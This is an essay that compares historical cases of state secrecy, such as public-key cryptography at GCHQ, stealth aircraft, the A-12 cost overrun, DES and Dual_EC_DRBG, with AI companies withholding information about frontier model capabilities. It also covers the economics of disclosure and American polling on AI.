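A disclosure made this late is hard to check. Campbell reports that historians objected because GCHQ had put typed-up copies on the web and would not show the originals, so nobody could rule out later changes. Leading cryptographers still accepted the claim in substance, including Diffie, who had heard rumours and had visited Ellis in 1982. Hannigan's *Front doors and strong locks* records that, nearly two decades after the release, a director of GCHQ handed over facsimiles of two of Ellis's 1970 papers. A hash like those Anthropic published for its undisclosed software flaws would have settled the matter, but only if GCHQ had published it in 1973. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell found that nobody had ever substantiated this.

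### The NSA and the academics, 1977–81

Once outsiders had the idea, the NSA tried to slow its spread. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that had published Diffie and Hellman, warning that papers on encryption might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) notes that Inman denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

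Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that Hellman had already asked the agency's staff which areas of research to avoid, and that they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that if he lost in court, the university could not go to jail for him. On 10 October 1977 Hellman presented his students' papers for them at a conference at Cornell, because a long court case would have been harder on them than on him, and the government took no action.

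Secrecy orders were a more direct threat. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device that George Davida, one of its professors, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to describe how the device worked to anyone except federal agencies. The penalty for doing so was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

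Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but his bill made no progress in Congress. The NSA also reviewed applications for research money, with mixed results. According to its internal history, the agency had let through an earlier grant to Rivest, which he used to develop RSA, because the proposal was too general for reviewers to notice the threat. In 1980 the agency objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, but the National Science Foundation funded both.

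A voluntary system survived. From the early 1980s, authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and could ignore its advice. By 1982 the system had handled about 46 papers. The agency saw a security problem in two, and in both cases the parties reached an agreement. Davida, the only member of the study group to vote against the plan, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried that a radical breakthrough might still be published. The system lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words to Stanford Magazine, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) describes one case where restraint failed. The NSA had asked Xerox to limit the circulation of a paper by one of its scientists, but a consultant who disagreed sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites.

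Inman later said the damage had been smaller than he feared, because foreign users were slow to adopt strong encryption. He also told the magazine that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect companies' secrets. The NSA kept more influence over national standards, including the Data Encryption Standard, and that influence left lasting suspicion.

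### How far the comparison with AI holds

Neither Cocks nor the academics who repeated his work needed any equipment. Matching a frontier model, however, takes so much computing power that few of the people who might otherwise rediscover a secret capability can do so.

It does not exclude the other leading AI companies, which are pursuing similar goals with similar methods. By contrast, few outsiders in the early 1970s were even interested in GCHQ's problem. An AI company may also develop a capability without aiming for it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software, and a rival that improves its models in the same general way can expect something similar. The spread that Ho and colleagues found among the ten best models of 2025 was narrow, equal to about four months of progress at the pace of the time. A secret about an AI capability is therefore likely to last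 months, rather than years as GCHQ's did. A company that had found a new method, or had far more chips than anyone else, might keep its lead for longer.

The cryptographic case may also make rediscovery look more reliable than it is, because the histories leave out secrets that no outsider has rediscovered and no owner has revealed. They do include cases like the rotor machine, the best-known cipher device of the twentieth century, which Diffie and Hellman mention four people invented at about the same time. Even for public-key cryptography, insiders and outsiders did not discover all the same things. Ellis admitted that nobody inside had anticipated the knapsack scheme, another early public-key method, which Merkle and Hellman published and Shamir later broke.

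The dispute over publication is a weaker guide to AI, because in 1977 the government was pressuring researchers who wanted to publish, whereas an AI company often has its own reasons to stay silent. Wallerstein thought voluntary review of cryptography papers was workable because the field had only a few dozen researchers and the NSA was expert in it. He doubted that other fields were similar. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they had customers from the start, and commercial demand ended the review system in cryptography.

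A short lead may still help an AI company more than a three-year lead helped GCHQ, because the company can use its model immediately. Defenders benefit from that lead only if they learn of the capability before a rival develops it.

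## Stealth aircraft: a capability announced while its workings stayed secret

GCHQ said nothing publicly about its invention for more than twenty years, and by then everyone was using the outsiders' version. The American government revealed stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, in stages. In August 1980 it announced that it could build them. In November 1988 it admitted that it had a stealth fighter, which had entered service five years earlier, and in April 1990 it showed the fighter to the public.

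### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. Engineers express the strength of an aircraft's echo as its radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would send back the same echo. An aircraft's shape and material can affect its radar cross-section much more than its size does.

A pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power reaching each square metre of the aircraft falls with the square of the distance, R. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The power that gets back to the radar is therefore proportional to

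σ / R⁴

The radar registers the aircraft only if this power exceeds some minimum, so its detection range varies with the fourth root of the radar cross-section, σ. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so making the cross-section 10,000 times smaller cuts the range to a tenth. A radar that can detect an ordinary bomber 200 km away would detect the stealthy one at 20 km. At 900 km/h, the ordinary bomber would need more than 13 minutes to reach the radar after being detected, and the stealthy one 80 seconds. Halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16%, so small reductions achieve little.

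*The Black Jet* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990) describes several methods that the American F-117, built by Lockheed, used to evade radar. Its surface consisted of flat panels angled to deflect radar waves away from the radar that sent them. A coating absorbed much of the rest, and screens over the air intakes hid the engines' highly reflective turbine blades.

Once the panels have deflected the main reflection, much of what remains comes from the edges where they meet. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to calculate this. The name of his theory dates from a talk he gave at a symposium in Gorky in 1962, according to his lecture notes (Ufimtsev, 2018). He set out the theory in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962), a book that anyone could buy. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971 and cleared the translation for public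 release. American designers later used the theory, so part of the method was public before the capability existed.

### The announcement of August 1980

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a small prototype called Have Blue, which first flew in December 1977. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said in *Statement by William J. Perry* (1980) it became clear in the summer of 1977 that the technology could defeat every existing air defence system. Officials raised spending on it about tenfold and classified the programme's existence. By 1980 annual spending was 100 times what it had been in 1977, and more people had to know about the programme.

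Two periodicals and a television report revealed the programme between 11 and 14 August 1980. Schemmer gave one of the first detailed accounts in *Armed Forces Journal*. He described several types of aircraft, some of them unmanned, and said that only a few dozen officials knew the details. On 22 August, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the story at a press conference, saying that the United States could build aircraft that "cannot be successfully intercepted with existing air defense systems" (*Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

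Perry then described a "new security line". The government would still protect the techniques, how well each one worked, the characteristics of particular aircraft, and the funding and schedules of particular programmes. But he said that stealth combined many techniques and that several different vehicles had flown.

President Carter was running for re-election against Ronald Reagan, who accused him of neglecting defence. Reagan's allies said the administration had leaked the secret deliberately, and The Press' *F.B.I. probe of leak* (1980) reported their claim that it had given the Soviet Union up to ten years' warning. Carter denied it, and a White House statement challenged his main accuser, the retired admiral Elmo Zumwalt, to produce a witness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* recorded another suspicion, that officials wanted to head off efforts in Congress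 to build a conventional bomber.

Brown argued that he could no longer credibly deny the programme and that confirming it was the best way to protect the details. *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details* quotes a critic who called giving out a little information "a strange strategy" for protecting it. In February 1981 a House subcommittee found that Brown had tried to make the administration look good in an election year and had seriously damaged national security, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*. Democrats held the House majority, so partisanship alone doesn't explain the finding.

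Brown's argument justifies admitting that the programme existed, but it is less convincing as a reason to advertise how well the aircraft worked. Outsiders could not check the aircraft's performance, and the publicity was useful to a president accused of weakness. The claim that the announcement did serious damage is also hard to support. F-117s bombed Baghdad in 1991, more than ten years after the announcement, without a loss, although Iraq's defences were weaker than the Soviet Union's.

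### What the public learned, and when

Lockheed and the Air Force built the F-117 in secret. It first flew on 18 June 1981 and entered service on 26 October 1983. Crews flew it only at night from a remote base in Nevada and could not tell their families where they had been. The Air Force used it in combat in Panama in December 1989, before putting it on display.

| What became public | When | What stayed secret |
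|---|---|---|
| Theory of how edges scatter radar waves | 1962 | Any military use of it |
| Existence of an American stealth programme, and a general claim about performance | August 1980 | Techniques, test figures, particular aircraft |
| Existence of the F-117 | November 1988 | Nearly everything except that it was stealthy |
| The aircraft seen up close, and its total cost of $6.56 billion | 1990 | Weapons carried and much about how it performed its missions |

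After 1980, outsiders knew that a stealth fighter was probable but had to guess what it looked like. The press called it the "F-19", partly because the Air Force's public numbering seemed to skip from F-18 to F-20. In 1986 the model company Testor began selling an F-19 kit with smooth, rounded surfaces. The name was wrong, and so was the shape, since the real aircraft was all flat panels. (Witnesses had reported earlier secret aircraft as UFOs.)

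Soviet planners could have learned more than the model-makers from the same announcements. They now knew that prototypes had flown and that the Americans thought the results worth a hundredfold increase in spending. This was reason enough to start work on better radars, though it did not show which kind to build. They did not need an exact radar cross-section either, because detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten makes the range wrong by a factor of only 1.8.

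### The few legislators who could ask

The F-117 was a special access programme. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a briefing for Congress, defines this as a programme with stricter controls than the usual rules for Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. Rank alone is not enough for access, and each person must need the information for a particular task. Even the existence of some of these programmes, known informally as "black", is classified. Auditors had counted about 200 approvals for special access programmes.

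In 1989 only the chairmen and senior minority members of four congressional defence panels, eight people, could see everything. Other members of those panels attended hearings. Legislators outside the panels generally had to apply for access through a chairman, and the Pentagon made the final decision. Personal staff generally got no clearance, and Maroni found no committee employee who could see every programme.

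The Pentagon argued that each additional person who knew made a leak more likely, and it had some evidence for this. *U.S. Security and Politics* reports that its officials believed informing Congress had made the 1980 disclosure inevitable. They also said that an enemy could learn which fields to target even from budget totals. Critics suspected that some managers used secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In 1986 two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70% of the money involved without harm.

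Secrecy did not guarantee security either. The General Accounting Office's *Information Security* (1986) criticised Lockheed's poor control of documents from one special access programme. A year later, Pentagon investigators looked at 607 contractor sites and, according to the House committee, found that a quarter of contractors' special access operations had never been inspected.

Congress responded in 1987 with a law requiring annual reports on these programmes. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* still forbids the Pentagon to start one until 30 days after it has notified the defence committees, although according to a note in the code, the annual reports stopped being compulsory at the end of 2021. The defence secretary can withhold sensitive details from the reports and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee named in the law, who make up at most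 twelve of the 535 members of Congress.

### The A-12 and its hidden overrun

The Navy ran the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, as a special access programme from the start. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it for no more than about $4.8 billion. Wayne Abba worked in the Pentagon office that routinely checked cost data on large contracts. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) recalls that classification kept the office from checking the data on this contract.

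The office gained access on 26 March 1990 through a review of four aircraft programmes. Its head, Gary Christle, compared the contractors' monthly reports with records from earlier aircraft. Within about two days he concluded that the contract, then 26 months old, would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

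Some people inside the programme had seen trouble earlier:

| Date | Who learned of a problem | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | The Navy's programme manager | His cost analyst projected an overrun of up to $200 million |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | They projected $500 million |
| Late March 1990 | Christle and his superiors | He projected at least $1 billion |
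| 4 April 1990 | John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition | Christle's estimate |
| 1 June 1990 | The Navy, officially | The contractors admitted an overrun they could not absorb |

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney heard the billion-dollar figure in a briefing on 5 April, but Betti gave it little weight because Christle was new to the programme. On 26 April Cheney assured Congress that the A-12 was doing well. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more for $1.2 billion, a day before the contractors' admission. Cheney refused to bail the contractors out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991. No A-12 had flown, and the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to the General Accounting Office (1991).

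Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, along with protective Navy officials, timid bureaucrats and over-optimistic contractors. A Navy inquiry found that the contractors' cost-control systems were good enough to reveal the problem and that managers had ignored them. One admiral withheld bad news from a superior. So secrecy did not cause the overrun, but it excluded an independent office that found the problem almost as soon as it was allowed to look.

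Access alone would not have kept Congress from being misled. The 1987 law had already required cost reports on the A-12, and by 1989 any member could ask for the aircraft's data. But the Navy's programme manager was replacing his own analyst's estimates with lower ones. Security rules also gave a contractor some control over its inspectors. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts had to hand their notes to General Dynamics for a security review, and one set disappeared.

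The F-117 was developed under the same kind of secrecy and first flew 31 months after the decision to build it. Its designers reused engines, brakes and other parts from existing aircraft, whereas the A-12's contractors had little experience with the advanced materials they needed. The two cases suggest that secrecy has less effect on whether a project succeeds than on how soon outsiders learn it is failing.

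### Why a research team might choose secrecy

Some people think secret teams are also more inventive. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) models mathematically how that could happen. The model concerns secrecy inside an organisation, where a researcher can test an idea without telling her manager. Both would benefit if the idea worked. But testing the idea or putting the result into use can cause a scandal. The person who authorises each step takes most of the blame for it, and the other takes a smaller share, x.

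For example, suppose a test causes 1.5 units of trouble for whoever authorises it and has a 20% chance of convincing the manager. A convincing idea is worth 10 to each of them, deploying it causes 4 units of trouble for the person who approves it, and x is a quarter. If the researcher asks permission, the manager expects to gain 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 from the test, which is less than 1.5, so he refuses. If she tests it secretly, she bears the 1.5 herself, but he will take most of the blame for deployment, leaving her with only 1. She expects to gain 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, which is more than 1.5, so she goes ahead.

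The manager also gains about 0.8, because he expects 1.2 and pays only a quarter of the cost of the test. He therefore has a reason not to ask what she is doing, even if finding out is free, because if he knew, he would have to stop it.

The model predicts that secret teams will abandon more ideas than open teams but have more radical successes. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two American projects from the early Cold War. In MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. CORONA produced the first reconnaissance satellite. Two chosen cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not that secret organisations innovate more on average.

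Stealth fits the model poorly. By Perry's account, senior officials knew about the technology in 1977 and increased its budget because they knew, so they were hiding it from outsiders rather than from one another. Maroni also reports that secrecy stops researchers in different programmes from learning from each other, a drawback the model leaves out. The Pentagon conceded that there was some loss but thought the security was worth it.

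### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like Perry, an AI company can announce what its technology does without revealing how it works. Anthropic did this when it announced Mythos Preview's abilities but kept its method and weights secret. The stealth case suggests that such secrecy can last for years, at least when the secret is a physical object on a guarded base, but a company that wants to sell its model has less time.

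The reasons for keeping a capability secret are weaker in AI, because the same system also serves civilians. Few Americans needed to change what they did after learning about stealth, and the warning was most useful to Soviet air defence planners. Banks, hospitals and software makers on the company's own side need to know if a model can break into ordinary software, and they can act on that warning without knowing how the company trained the model.

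Oversight is also weaker. The Pentagon's secrets belonged to the government and Congress paid for them, so Congress could demand reports and cut off the money. An AI company owns its secrets and mostly raises its own funds. Governments run some classified tests of AI models, but the United States has no settled system entitling particular legislators to know what a company's best internal model can do. Outside evaluators partly fill the gap, usually on terms the company has agreed to. When a company can redact their reports, it has some of the power that General Dynamics had over the analysts' notes.

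The A-12 suggests what a better system would need. Christle succeeded because he had the contractors' raw monthly figures, records of earlier projects to compare them with, and no stake in the aircraft. But his warning did not change the decision in time, because it went to an official who preferred the programme's own assurances. An AI evaluator who sees only a company's summary is in the position Congress was in. Access to the test records would still leave the evaluator in Christle's position if they could report only to the company's managers.

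Joseph and Poznansky's model suggests raising x as a further remedy. In the example above, raising it from 0.25 to 0.7 lowers the researcher's expected return from a secret test to 1.44, which is less than the test costs her, so she drops it. A law that held AI executives responsible for dangers they had chosen not to learn about would have a similar effect. It would also stop some worthwhile research, which in the model is one reason Congress tolerates secrecy in defence.

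## Why silence is taken as bad news

When people know that someone is keeping a secret, they draw conclusions from the secrecy itself. A job applicant who leaves his exam results off his CV, for example, probably did badly. In 1981 two American economists published much stronger versions of this argument, concluding that under certain conditions nobody can hide bad news by saying nothing.

### Apples in a box

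Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He may not lie, but he may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague. If he writes "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

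Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose facts as well as forbid them to lie. His result suggests that forbidding lies is enough when buyers can check claims at no cost, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The proof relies on the buyer's estimates being right on average. If silence made some products look better than they were, it would have to make others look worse, and the sellers of those would speak up.

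### When disclosure has a price

Suppose AI companies' hidden risk is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each company wants outsiders to think its risk is low. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume each had the average risk, 5. If disclosure had no drawbacks, every company below 5 would then disclose. The silent companies would now average 7.5, so those between 5 and 7.5 would disclose too, and so on until only companies at 10 had no reason to disclose.

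Now suppose that disclosure gives away trade secrets, and that a company minds this as much as looking 2 points riskier. It will disclose only if its true risk plus 2 is less than the risk outsiders assume for silent companies. Let t be the risk at which a company doesn't care either way. The silent companies lie between t and 10 and average (t + 10) / 2, so

t + 2 = (t + 10) / 2

which gives t = 6. Companies below 6 disclose. Those above 6 stay silent, and outsiders judge them all to be at 8. A company at 7 looks worse than it is, but it puts up with this because disclosing would leave it as badly off as looking like a 9. A company at 9 looks better than it is.

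Robert Verrecchia published a general version of this argument in 1983. As Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises it, the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before a firm discloses it. In the example, a cost of c puts the dividing line at 10 − 2c:

| Cost of disclosing | Companies that disclose | Share staying silent | Risk assumed for silent companies |
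|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Those below 9 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 2 | Those below 6 | 40% | 8 |
| 4 | Those below 2 | 80% | 6 |
| 5 or more | None | 100% | 5 |

The less a company loses by disclosing, the worse its silence looks. If the loss is 5 or more, outsiders learn nothing from silence, because even the safest company keeps quiet. If companies could cut the loss from 2 to 0.5, perhaps by showing their results to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, most of the silent ones would come forward, and outsiders would have good reason to worry about the rest.

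The companies as a group gain nothing from disclosure, because outsiders' estimates average 5 whether anyone discloses or not. When disclosing gives away secrets worth 2 points, 60% of companies disclose and each loses those 2 points. If all the companies could agree to say nothing, they would be better off by 1.2 points on average. An industry may therefore oppose disclosure rules even though its safer members would disclose voluntarily. The public would lose from an agreement to stay silent, because it could no longer tell the safe companies from the dangerous ones.

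Companies may also stay silent because they don't know the answer. Milgrom suggested studying cases where the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has. Suppose disclosure is free, but a random quarter of the companies have not measured their risk and cannot prove that they haven't. Companies that have measured a risk above about 6.7 can then hide among them. Half of all companies stay silent, and half of the silent ones do so because they have not measured their risk. Outsiders assume a risk of about 6.7 for each silent company. If a company says its tests are unfinished, outsiders can't tell whether that is true or whether it is hiding a high risk.

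### Which assumptions hold for AI

The argument that silence always gives bad news away depends on several assumptions, and most of them hold only partly for frontier AI.

- The company knows its own risk. In fact a company can underestimate its own model, as Anthropic risked doing with Mythos Preview. Richarson cites a later result of Verrecchia's that firms with less precise information disclose less of it.
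- Outsiders know that there is something to disclose. They do for a model on sale, but they may not have heard of an internal one. GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography gave nothing away because nobody knew it had an invention.
- Companies tell the truth, or outsiders can catch them if they don't. Anyone can test some claims about a released model. Milgrom's proof requires more than this, since the buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can do that from outside an AI company.
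- Disclosure is free. It isn't, because it can help both rivals and attackers.
- The audience listens and can take everything in. Milgrom also considers a buyer with room for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst thing reported. A legislator with an hour to spend on a 200-page system card is in much the same position.
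- Everyone agrees on what counts as good news. All of Grossman's buyers want more apples, but a powerful new capability is good news to an investor and bad news to someone defending a bank's network. If the company says nothing, the investor should conclude that the model is weak and the defender that it is dangerous.

The last of these seems the most damaging to the argument, since the two conclusions can't both be right. Silence about AI is better evidence of bad news in narrower cases. If a company has published the same safety score for every earlier model and leaves it out for the newest, the result was probably bad. Readers can see the gap, they agree on which scores are good, and publishing one more would take almost no effort.

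Grossman's partial answer for qualities that buyers can't check is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious of a carmaker that offers less than full cover. An AI company could similarly accept liability for the damage its model does. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, whereas the harm from a model depends partly on who uses it. A company also can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

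### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher for a bank that wanted to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The NSA gave IBM technical advice on the cipher, and the American government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read encrypted messages.

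Much of the suspicion was about eight tables called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. By 1976 Hellman, Diffie and others had worked out several of the design rules from the tables. They could see signs that the tables had been chosen deliberately, but nobody would tell them why.

Coppersmith finally explained it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, where the team had known since 1974 about an attack that outsiders later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes a message with the key by comparing them bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With the key 0011, the fragments 1010 and 0110 become 1001 and 0101. The originals differ in their first two bits, and so do the results,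 as they would with any key. The attacker can therefore follow the difference into the S-boxes without knowing the key. If an S-box turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can guess how the difference will pass through all sixteen rounds of scrambling. Pairs of messages that fit the guess help the attacker deduce the key.

IBM chose tables in which no input difference leads to the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs. The attacker therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly at each table the difference reaches, and other rules forced the difference to spread to many tables. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently worked out the attack, they estimated that breaking DES would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine.

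The secret rules had therefore made the cipher stronger. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept them secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers and reduced America's lead in cryptography. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but readers could check his claim about the cipher's strength, because the tables had been public since the mid-1970s and open researchers had published the attack in 1990. According to an encyclopedia article, *Data Encryption Standard*, the tables resist it much better than random ones would. Coppersmith also admits that, as far as he could remember, the designers had left out a rule that would have given more protection against linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed later.

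Critics also complained that the key was too short. They had been wrong about the tables, whose purpose was secret, but they were right about the key, and anyone could check this because its length was public. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. A machine that tried a billion a second would need more than two years to try them all, but a thousand such machines would need less than a day. May's *Cyphernomicon* mentions that Diffie and Hellman analysed such a search in the mid-1970s, and that Michael Wiener later designed a machine, on paper, that could find a key in days. The article on the *Data Encryption Standard* notes that the version chosen after consultation with the NSA was weaker against this kind of search.

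### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the body that had adopted DES, published several standard methods for generating random numbers. Computers use such numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relied on two fixed values, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen.

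In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the values could have built in a back door. A simplified version uses remainders on division by 17, as in the earlier example of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Let the fixed values be 3 and 5, and the generator's secret internal number be 7. The generator outputs 3⁷ mod 17, which is 11, and takes 5⁷ mod 17, which is 10, as its next internal number. With realistically large numbers, someone who sees the output has no known quick way to work out the next internal number. But suppose the designer picked 5 because it equals 3⁵ mod 17. The designer can then calculate 11⁵ mod 17, which is also 10, and predict every later output. The real method used points on a curve and dropped 16 bits from each output, so the designer would have had to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

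Shumow and Ferguson proved that a back door was possible, but not that anybody had the secret exponent, and they accused no one. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in 2014 it dropped the method from its recommendations. The leak is strong evidence that the NSA built a back door, but not proof, since nobody has publicly produced the exponent.

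The NSA was equally secretive about both standards, although it was protecting a strength in the S-boxes and, apparently, a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. An agency that hates to disclose anything belongs in the last row of the table above, where silence reveals nothing. But explaining the S-boxes would have revealed a powerful attack, while an honest designer of Dual_EC_DRBG could have generated the two values by a public procedure without giving anything away. Grossman's reasoning therefore applies much better to Dual_EC_DRBG, where the suspicion was apparently right.

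### UFO reports and cover stories

Grossman assumes the seller doesn't lie, but officials guarding a secret sometimes do. In 1955 the CIA began testing the U-2, a spy plane that flew above 60,000 feet when most airliners stayed below 20,000. Early U-2s were silver and could look like fiery objects at sunrise and sunset. *A Die-hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a CIA history of the agency's interest in UFOs, describes how investigators on the Air Force's UFO project, Blue Book, checked sightings with the CIA's U-2 staff. When a U-2 was responsible, they kept it secret by blaming natural phenomena such as ice crystals. Haines thinks the deception was perhaps justified but fed later conspiracy theories.

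Some of the lies protected very little. Haines tells of two elderly sisters in Chicago who thought they had recorded a message from space. A CIA officer obtained the tape, and the agency found it was Morse code from an American radio station. When a UFO enthusiast named Leon Davidson asked who the officer was, the Air Force falsely said he was one of its own. Another CIA officer, wearing an Air Force uniform, then visited Davidson and later told him the government had destroyed the tape to save space. Davidson, who had come to suspect the first officer worked for the CIA, was furious.

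Haines's best-known claim is that spy planes accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. The Independent carried the claim in an Associated Press story, and David reports in *CIA About UFOs of the 1950s and '60s* that the CIA tweeted "It was us" in December 2014.

The evidence for the figure is poor. In a forum post, *Claim*, NorCal Dave traced it to the recollections of two former officials. One was James Cunningham, who had run the U-2 programme day to day. The other had worked on a later spy plane and spoke to Haines by telephone in 1994. Blue Book received 12,618 reports between 1947 and 1969, and NorCal Dave roughly estimates that the planes would have had to cause more than 4,000 of them for the figure to be right.

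Sheaffer (2015), in *Did CIA U2 flights really cause 50% of UFO Sightings?*, reports that Robert Friend, who ran Blue Book from about 1958 to 1963, called the claim "absolutely not true" and could not recall a single case. Friend was also relying on memory, but he had been in charge of the reports. A reader commenting on the same page suggests an explanation, quoting the writer Curtis Peebles. Cunningham had said "Hell, they were half of them", but only about the reports that Blue Book sent to the U-2 staff as possible matches. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the planes caused some sightings, and the CIA's histories turned a remark about a small group of reports into a claim about thousands.

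*The Wall Street Journal* reported a more deliberate deception in June 2025. A Pentagon review had found that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada. He was trying to distract attention from the stealth fighter.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Could outsiders test the suspicion? | What officials did | Time until correction |
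|---|---|---|---|
| Data Encryption Standard | Yes, once they had rediscovered the attack | Published the cipher but not the reasons for its design | 13 years until the attack was public, 17 until a designer's account |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | They could show that a back door was possible, but not that anyone held the secret to it | Recommended a method with unexplained values | 7 years until the leak |
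| UFO reports | Hardly, without the flight records | Gave false explanations | About 40 years, and the figures are still in dispute |

Critics of DES could discover their mistake without the government's help because they had the cipher. In the UFO case, the evidence was in official files, so the correction had to come from the same institutions that had misled people. UFO sceptics and believers both rejected the correction's headline figure. Past lies may have made them less willing to believe it, but the figure was weak enough to be rejected on its merits.

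A released AI model is like DES in that outsiders can keep testing it whatever the company says. An unreleased one is more like the U-2. Mistaken guesses about what it can do should still not last for decades, because rivals will probably have something similar within months. But a rival's model can't show what a company's executives knew about a danger, or when they knew it. Outsiders would need the company's records for that, and might wait years for a lawsuit or a leak to reveal them. If the company had blamed a delayed release on a chip shortage when the real reason was a failed safety test, people who learned this would have reason to doubt its other explanations, including the true ones.

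## What surveys and experiments show about secrecy and trust

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and more Americans view AI unfavorably than favorably. It is harder to show that secrecy is the reason. Pollsters ask about jobs, regulation and human extinction, but rarely about what companies conceal, and most experiments on openness concern governments.

### American opinion in 2026

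The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The majority does not seem to depend on which answers are offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives 63% for a February survey in which another 16% were not sure. Only 21% told Pew that the pace was right or too slow, compared with 35% in the later poll, so most of the unsure seem to be people who would otherwise have chosen one of those two answers.

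Wording matters more when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from March to October 2026, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a question that left almost nobody in the middle, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Much of the difference between the 9% and 42% positive shares probably comes from the middle answer in Pew's survey.

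Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. Polls of volunteers who sign up online can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

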